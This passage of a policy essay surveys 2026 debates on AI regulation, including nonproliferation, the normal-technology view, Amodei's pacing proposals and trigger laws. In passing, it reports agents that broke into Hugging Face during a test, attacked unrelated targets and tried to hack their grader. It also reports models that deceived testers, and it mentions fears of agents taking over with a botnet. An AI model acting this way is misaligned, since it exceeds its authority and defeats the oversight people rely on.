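Nonproliferation policies, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights, aim to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they can work for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licence requirement. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though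 the need for enriched uranium was a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable bottleneck for AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that successfully keeping AI scarce would create new dangers. If a few companies supply the models behind most applications, a single flaw can expose many applications at once, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. And a country that relied on scarcity would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

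By 2026 they estimated that the best models were at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. Restrictions could delay access by only that long, they argued, so governments should put resilience first. But the delay may be more useful than this suggests, because governments could renew it for each new model. Defenders would then stay a few months ahead of many attackers, though the benefit would depend on what they managed to do with that time. The lead would do little against a hostile state with its own frontier model.

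### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The American journalist Derek Thompson admires the 2025 essay, and in May 2026 he accepted much of its account of the economy, since growth and employment still looked ordinary. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he asked what would follow if the normal view were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that Thompson points to cyber and biological dangers, and that he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because new risks emerge that even its developers don't know about. In their account, he thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

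Thompson left the rules vague, so Narayanan and Kapoor supplied their own definition. An intervention becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

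The Gottheimer bill has two of these features. It is precautionary, and it burdens developers instead of the hackers who might misuse their models, but Congress would have to pass it in the ordinary way. The president issued the June order alone, but developers don't have to take part. Narayanan and Kapoor placed such an order low on their scale when it was still a rumour. So the list is more useful for raising questions about a proposal than for scoring it.

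They also ask people who favour restrictions where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open weights or require approval for every new model. If no limit is stated, they expect demands for government power to grow as AI improves. Their example is encryption, which the American government once tried to restrict for fear it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The reply also mentions a counterexample. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance. History therefore gives reason to be suspicious of new government powers, but it doesn't show that they are always a mistake.

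### Attackers need not wait

In the same reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their claim that AI will change the economy gradually is therefore no reason to worry less about misuse. Their case for worrying less about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

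Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained the most because they had deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development. But when malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, which would put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

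Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of diffusion explains why. A hospital that wants to use AI to find and repair its security weaknesses has to buy the tool, train its staff and check that no repair disables equipment that patients depend on. These same obstacles delay the economic benefits of AI. An attacker only has to find one unrepaired flaw. Slow diffusion is reassuring about jobs, but in cybersecurity it leaves organisations exposed for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can accept their economic argument without their safety argument because the two barely overlap, but in cybersecurity they do overlap, and the economic argument weakens the safety one.

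It follows that funding for defenders is urgent, as proponents of the normal-technology view say, and that a head start for defenders is more valuable than they acknowledge. They do grant that restricting access might help in the short run. But if hospitals adopt new tools as slowly as their theory predicts, a head start of a few weeks would help a large software company much more than a small hospital.

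Biological attacks are different, because the attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills. Governments can block those steps without restricting AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would help whether or not the attacker got the instructions from AI. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI could still do great harm merely by lowering the technical skill required. As AI lowers it, whether governments actually put the screening in place matters more.

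### What if governments don't prepare?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments' record so far is poor. Resilience depends on legislators funding it, agencies working together, and warnings reaching thousands of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think decades of accumulating procedures and veto points have left the American federal government bad at such work. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, on which the two camps agree.

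Restrictions on AI companies are more tempting because the president can impose some of them alone, and the burden falls first on companies that many voters already blame for the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather repair the ordinary process of government. They warn that governments that neglect resilience will eventually have to take measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

That is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it doesn't much help an official who expects the investment not to happen. That official must choose between restrictions as a weak government would enforce them and resilience as the same government would fund it. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how restrictions would fail in practice, but much of the resilience they compare them with does not exist yet. This doesn't prove that restrictions are better, because a government that can't coordinate its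 agencies might also run a licensing system badly. But the q in the sum, the share of dangerous releases that a policy would stop, has a counterpart for resilience, and nobody has shown that this counterpart is high.

### The exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more open about what could overturn their view. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the framework would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because the obstacles outside those systems would remain. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if this happened. In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made the exception part of the main claim, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that builds better AI. He still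 denied that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Some people in the industry think that point is close. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably call this another estimate without a basis. In an August 2026 essay listed on AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, they used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. In October, Narayanan was still defending the wider view in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an interview with Klein (2026).

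The pair have said that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. An official who had followed their advice would then need to make large changes quickly. In 2025 they planned to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system that would show when agents became capable enough to transform particular fields. The guide announcing the plan does not say what governments should do when the system gives a warning.

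## The case for acting before the proof arrives

A warning that AI agents have become much more capable helps only if governments still have time to respond. People who want immediate binding safeguards doubt that governments would have enough time. They argue that AI improves exponentially while legislation takes years, so a government that waits for visible harm will act too late, after AI has advanced further. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, also can't be undone.

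Suppose a law takes three years from the first serious accident to enforcement, and some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. The measure will double six times before the law is enforced, so officials will be applying it to models that are, by that measure, 64 times as capable as the one that caused the accident. If capability doubles only once a year, the models will be eight times as capable. Danger may not grow as fast, since a model can score much better on a test without gaining any new way to hurt people, and the doubling might stop. But even an eightfold improvement would make it hard to write a good rule by studying the last accident.

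### Dario Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He relies on scaling laws, which predict how a model's general abilities grow with the computing power used to build it. If they hold for another year or two, he expects developers will probably have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take longer than that to pass a law.

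Amodei says he could already see in 2023 where AI was heading, but he did not ask for strict rules then. Anthropic thought future models might help people make biological weapons, or might themselves act in ways that threatened humanity. But nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He saw a high risk that any law would create pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers. Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 for a similar reason.

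Amodei supported transparency rules that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could use that information to write better-targeted laws later. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he called for a federal transparency standard instead. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he wanted a law, even though the leading companies already published such information, because their incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful. Anthropic also supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois.

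Amodei changed his position after Mythos, Anthropic's own model, showed that frontier models pose serious risks to computer security. He thinks that biological risks may soon follow, and that dangers from AI acting autonomously may come not long after. Mythos is direct evidence about cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence about biological ones, so a legislator could reasonably accept the cyber rules and still want more evidence for the rest. Amodei is therefore asking governments to act when there is evidence of some of the dangers he lists, but before most of them have been proven.

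His model for the new rules is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. Frontier models would have to go through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a proposal called the Advanced AI Framework, which would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

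An independent evaluator would then examine the developer's models and its unedited risk report, and publish an assessment. A government agency could step in if this work was not done, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

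The comparison with aviation is imperfect. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets detailed safety standards, whereas under Anthropic's framework a developer could release a model as long as a competent evaluator had found no significant risk. That is less reassuring because tests miss so much. Still, the framework goes further than the one OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

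### Slowing down as well as testing

The power to block releases does little to stop a model from causing damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. By September, Amodei wanted to slow development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The Hugging Face agents worried him because they had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

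Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies could keep training models but would have to take time to make each one safe.

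He still thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about those dangers, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. It is sensible to require of any delay that researchers can use the time well. Officials can check this, since a company that asks for time should be able to say what research it will do and later show what it found.

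Many people who work on frontier models had asked for something more modest in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they are asking for the means to slow down later and do not say that anyone should slow down now.

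The letter's signatories disagree about much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is good evidence that many insiders worry about losing control of the pace, but not that they support any particular restriction.

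Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, makes the case from outside the AI companies. He led the *International AI Safety Report*, but he is blunter when he speaks for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on September 23, he said that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He added that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

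Digi24's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct* reports that Bengio, in an interview with the Guardian, compared the situation with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments moved quickly once they saw the danger. Around the time of the interview, 42 foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, warned that by the time the danger is obvious to the public it may be too late to act. The pandemic is an awkward precedent for that warning, because governments acted only after people had begun to die.

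In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei turned his ideas into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the proposal would now let authorities stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Developers would also have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this wait and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

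### Precaution and expected value

These proposals rest on the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is a modest demand, since it rules out only one excuse for delay. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests a stronger version.

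The main alternative is expected value, the method used earlier for the hypothetical review. Under this method, a safeguard is worth paying for only if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Suppose a safeguard has a certain cost of 50 and would prevent a possible loss of 10,000. It breaks even if the probability of the loss is 0.5%, because the expected loss is then also 50. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss is 100 and the safeguard is worth paying for. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10 and it isn't.

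The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament fall on both sides of that line. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and at that probability the expected loss in the example would be 300. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, which would make the expected loss 38.

An official who cannot choose between two probabilities can average them. If 1% and 0.1% seem equally plausible, the average is 0.55%, the expected loss is 55, and the safeguard is barely worth its cost. The average depends mostly on the higher estimate, so people who take a catastrophe even fairly seriously will often favour precaution. But the official had no better basis for the equal weights than for the original probabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unreliable estimates also applies to the average.

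In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested that it is reasonable to ignore the probabilities and guard against the worst realistic outcome when three conditions hold. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, find the worst outcome of the risky options unacceptable, and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The case for restricting AI arguably meets the first two conditions but has trouble meeting the third. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and few people would consider that gain unimportant.

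### What the argument rests on without the number

In Part 2, Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether anyone makes them hold back a dangerous one. If he is right, the total risk matters less than how much a safeguard reduces it. In the example, the safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the probability by half a percentage point, whether from 10% to 9.5% or from 1% to 0.5%. Officials who disagree sharply about the danger could therefore support the same rule, and even someone terrified of AI should reject a rule that wouldn't reduce the risk.

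This makes the disagreement more practical, but officials still have to estimate how well the rule would work (q in the earlier sum), and they have little evidence about that either.

The argument has better support in what researchers have already observed. Mythos showed that a model can have dangerous skills, and the Hugging Face attack showed agents pursuing a goal in ways that nobody had authorised. Neither case is enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but together they make one possible route to it easier to describe. A fire inspector who finds faulty wiring and a locked exit can order repairs without calculating the chance of a fire. But the inspector can rely on thousands of past fires to judge which faults matter, and AI regulators would have far fewer cases to learn from.

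The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to act early, but a weaker one if the rule becomes hard to remove, as advocates of waiting fear. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for a measure that costs little, that officials can withdraw, and that addresses a danger whose parts they have already seen. A requirement to test models for serious cyber skills before release fits that description fairly well, while a permanent limit on AI research does not.

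### Which precaution?

People who accept the case for acting early still disagree about what governments should do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically. The precautionary principle can't settle whether 60 days, a pause or a ban is right. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle give no guidance when every option, including regulation, carries some risk.

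Anthropic's framework addresses this by being specific. It names four risks, has an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and suggests that the agency act only on listed violations. Developers could challenge its decisions in court. These limits also partly answer an objection from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could shut it down. Governments without such a procedure may use blunter powers. According to LawAI, the Trump administration used export controls on June 12 to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access.

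The framework is weaker against an objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in the future, so reviewing models one at a time could end up approving dangerous work. If they are right, more careful procedures won't help much, and governments will have to rely on broader limits or on defences that work even when a test misses a danger. Anthropic also recommends investing in such defences, and notes that stockpiles and disease surveillance take years to build.

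### The cost of going more slowly

Restrictions that slow AI progress can also postpone medical treatments, and some patients will then die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. An official who leaves such deaths out of the calculation underestimates the safeguard's cost. If counting them raises that cost in the example from 50 to 200, the safeguard is justified only when the probability of disaster is above 2%.

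Amodei replies that progress would still seem fast. In the June essay he also said that a new drug typically takes 7–8 years to get through American or European regulation, and proposed reforms to shorten that time. A single 90-day wait is small by comparison, but several could add up. If four successive models were each delayed by 90 days and developers couldn't use the time for other improvements, the last would arrive about a year late. Patients would lose less if companies could still use existing models for medical research while they waited to build better ones.

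### Rivals who may not stop

Slowing down is also risky if competitors don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Each company may prefer that everyone slows down, but whatever the others do, it gains by going faster. So all of them race, and all end up worse off than if they had all slowed down. A law can change this within one country by binding every company there at once, but it can't do the same for companies abroad.

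President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He hopes this will keep American companies far enough ahead to be careful, but it could also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.

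Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length and China didn't slow down, two to four waits would use up that lead. This is a serious objection to a long slowdown by one country, but a weak one to a single short review. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that America's lead gives it more room to slow down than Amodei allows. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and his reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first. If China agreed to stop, that danger would disappear, but the benefits would still be a reason not to pause.

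### Rules that companies ask for

Critics of the slowdown also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example to hold back smaller competitors. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. Bengio rejects the charge, arguing that slower growth would cost the leading companies money. That isn't a complete answer, because a rule that costs a large company money can still benefit it by costing its rivals more.

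Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most small companies, and a new competitor would face the full requirements only once it was large. Le Pogam thinks established companies with many lawyers would still have the advantage. The thresholds make regulatory capture less of a worry for ordinary start-ups than for the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

There is more direct evidence for the opposite suspicion, that companies call for strong rules in public and lobby for weak ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said in response to Part 2 that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. That bill, the October draft, would have let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Amodei now opposes broad limits on what states can do, and says he will make passing his five principles one of his top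 priorities. Bullock, who agrees with many of those principles, suggests writing the strong federal bill that the essay describes, as a test of whether Anthropic will support it.

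## The case for preparing now and deciding later

Bullock and Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), have also proposed a strategy for governments that aren't ready to choose between strong rules and none. Governments would avoid strict rules for now while quickly building the ability to write and enforce good ones. The two call this radical optionality because it aims to give democratic governments as many workable options as possible.

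Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should manage them.
- A transformative technology with military as well as civilian uses will need some government oversight.
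- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

*Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay, gives the same four. In a preview of the essay's website, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The case for holding off on strict rules depends on something like this fifth claim, and there the full essay relies on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Building capacity makes sense without it, since an official who expects disaster also wants good information and expert staff.

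The fourth assumption separates this position from simply waiting for evidence. If an agency could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month, it would lose little by starting late.

### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock begin with rules that require companies to disclose information. Transparency rules make companies publish documents that anyone can study, while reporting rules make them give an agency details too sensitive to publish. California and New York already have transparency rules. Winter and Bullock's example of a reporting rule is one that the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety-test results and how they protected their model weights. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive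 order behind it.

Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. This matters for AI because releasing a model as capable as Mythos without warning would probably have been legal.

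Winter and Bullock also want agencies, not legislators, to define which models a law covers, so that the definition can change quickly. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold. A flexible definition has drawbacks, though, because agencies are less accountable to voters, and the $100 million threshold had probably reassured start-ups that the law would never cover them.

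Governments can use this information only if they have people who understand it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the American government, gets about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. Winter and Bullock would establish CAISI in law, give it more money and a wider role, and consider a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Model weights also need protection, because a government can't usefully delay the release of a dangerous model that a foreign state has already stolen. Winter and Bullock want detailed voluntary standards for securing weights, which the government could make a condition of its grants and contracts.

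The case for preparing now also includes stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws before it has a federal replacement. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so the ban would have been hard to reverse.

### How small is the burden?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They describe the abandoned reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send one email each every few months. This description leaves out the work of running the tests and writing up the results, but the leading companies already do much of this. The claim of negligible burdens is fair for reporting and whistleblower protection.

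It is weaker for audits, which they admit are "not quite as light-touch", and weaker again for compulsory testing. They regret that Congress has not taken seriously a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to create a federal evaluation programme. Such a programme could impose the same delays as the Gottheimer bill, depending on how long the tests took and whether a developer had to wait for the results.

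The "radical" part of the proposal is how much governments should spend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes Winter and Bullock as recommending "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of helping with such an important invention would justify the expense many times over. The same reasoning would justify almost any measure, since almost any measure has some chance of helping, but a government that hires experts for one programme can't use them in another. The argument supports a large budget for preparation but doesn't show how to divide it.

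### If-then commitments

Governments that have built this capacity still have to decide when to use it. One reader of a later article by Bullock called this decision the harder problem. If-then commitments are meant to settle part of it in advance.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains if-then commitments, an idea he worked on in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A company or regulator chooses a "tripwire", a capability that would make a model dangerous, and names the safeguards that must be in place for any model that has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer waits until they are.

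His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model whose advice could give someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. Once a model crosses this tripwire, its developer would have to reliably prevent users from getting such help and store the model's weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

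Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached this tripwire, because that would require people to make and release a weapon. Researchers could give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, but that is slow and expensive. Most testers therefore set the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but testers learn much less when a model does well, since answering questions about biology is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests show that the tripwire may be near.

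People who disagree about when AI will gain a dangerous capability can accept the same commitment to add safeguards if it does. Those who think the capability is imminent expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to need little more than tests. But this method suits only some dangers. Karnofsky thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting.

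### Putting the trigger into law

Legislators can apply the same idea by passing a trigger law, which takes effect only if a named measurement crosses a set threshold. The United States already extends unemployment benefits this way when a state's unemployment rises far enough. Winter and Bullock include conditional rules among their flexible tools. A trigger law reduces the pacing problem because legislators finish most of the drafting and bargaining before the danger arrives.

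An unemployment rate is a much easier trigger to use than an AI capability. Statisticians publish it regularly, using a settled method, and the people who measure it don't bear the consequences. An AI trigger law would have to say who runs the tests, how hard they must try to draw out a model's abilities, and what happens if the results are unclear. It would also need a way to end the rule if the danger turned out to be small.

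Choosing the wrong trigger is easy. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, lists commitments that someone might have written in 2020. Under them, developers would pause if a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and the post concludes that companies should pause. Another reading is that some items were poor triggers, because a model can deceive a tester in an experiment without being able to do much damage. Legislators would also have to choose between a trigger based on early signs and one based on a dangerous ability.

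### When is it worth waiting?

A hypothetical example shows how preparing can be better than acting at once or waiting. Suppose binding rules would leave society 20 units worse off if AI turns out to be modest and 60 units better off if it turns out to be transformative. Officials put the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. The expected value of adopting the rules now is therefore 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20, or 4 units.

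Officials could instead wait until they know which kind of AI they have, and adopt the rules only if it is transformative. They would avoid the loss of 20 but get only part of the gain, because some damage would already have happened. If s is the share of the gain that survives the delay, waiting is worth 0.3 × 60 × s, or 18s. They could also spend 2 now on staff, tests and draft rules that would let them act faster later, raising s from 0.5 to 0.8.

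| Choice | Result if AI is modest | Result if AI is transformative | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt rules now | −20 | 60 | 4 |
| Wait, and half the gain survives | 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Wait, and a tenth of the gain survives | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Spend 2 on capacity, then wait | −2 | 46 | 12.4 |

Waiting without preparation is as good as acting now if about 22% of the gain survives (18 × s = 4, so s ≈ 0.22). If less would survive, officials should act now. How much survives depends on how soon evidence arrives and how fast governments respond to it.

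With the other figures unchanged, preparing is best only for people who put the probability of transformative AI between about 11% and 56%. Above that range, acting now is better. Below it, officials should wait, because the 2 spent on capacity is more than it is likely to save.

Winter and Bullock would say that 60 is far too small a gain for something comparable to the Industrial Revolution. But a larger gain helps the case for acting now more than the case for preparing. If the gain were 6,000 and nothing else changed, acting now would be better than preparing at any probability above about 1.5%. To resist that conclusion, they have to argue, as they do, that early rules would often be wrong. If early rules achieved only half the gain of 60, acting now would be worth −5 instead of 4.

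An official who doesn't trust the probabilities at all needs another method, such as minimax regret, which compares each policy's worst shortfall.

### Learning by waiting or by using

The example assumes that officials find out what kind of AI they have just by waiting. Two economic models differ on this point. Both are about how fast society should adopt a new technology, so caution in them means using AI more slowly, not writing rules later.

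Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that raises productivity but may prove dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. If the danger is real, some of the sectors that adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm. Unregulated firms don't take this into account, since they don't bear all of the damage.

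In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans considers the case where people discover harms by using AI in the real world. Slow adoption then also delays the discovery. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can stop using the technology when something goes wrong. Suppose a flaw harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but use by 50,000 people would almost certainly reveal it.

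Gans's model fits a product like Epic's sepsis tool, because its failures became clear in hospitals, which could switch it off. Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits open weights better, because publishing them is irreversible. Widespread use is also a dangerous way to find out whether an AI model can help someone start a pandemic.

Winter and Bullock's measures would be useful in either case. Tests let officials learn something about AI before people use it, and incident reports let them learn from what happens afterward. Better tests would also weaken Gans's reason for hurrying, because society would depend less on AI users to discover the harm.

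### If there is little time left

In *Import AI 405*, published in March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote that he had so far advocated only no-regret policies, including independent testing of models, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He asked whether these would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!"

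Clark listed measures that might be necessary on such a short timeline but that people would regret if the timeline proved wrong. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made work unpleasant and slowed research. Governments could require third parties to test models before release. People worried about AI could publicise, or even demonstrate, particular ways to misuse it, though this could inspire criminals, or damage their own credibility if nothing happened. He did not say which he would choose.

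In May 2026 Clark endorsed all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2025, because a measure can be worth taking even if it isn't sufficient. In a July article for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) also granted that people confident in the case for restriction would find radical optionality too weak, though he thought they should still prefer it to the status quo.

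Short timelines are a bigger problem for the strategy than this concession suggests. Winter and Bullock assume that capacity takes years to build. If transformative AI is only a year away, much of what governments pay for now won't be ready when they need it. In the invented example, capacity that raised s only from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 1.8 and cost 2, so it wouldn't be worth buying. An official who expects transformative AI that soon should prioritize preparations that work within months, such as reporting channels and draft legislation, and has a stronger reason to accept some measures on Clark's list.

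### Could governments misuse the capacity?

Officials who can regulate AI easily may do so too soon. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also say that gathering information and hiring experts gives officials few powers they could abuse. Clark's one reservation was that a determined government can turn a modest power into a much more forceful one.

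In the invented example, society would lose 20 if the new capacity led officials to impose needless rules when AI was modest. Preparing would still be better than simply waiting as long as, in a world of modest AI, the chance of that mistake stayed below about 24%.

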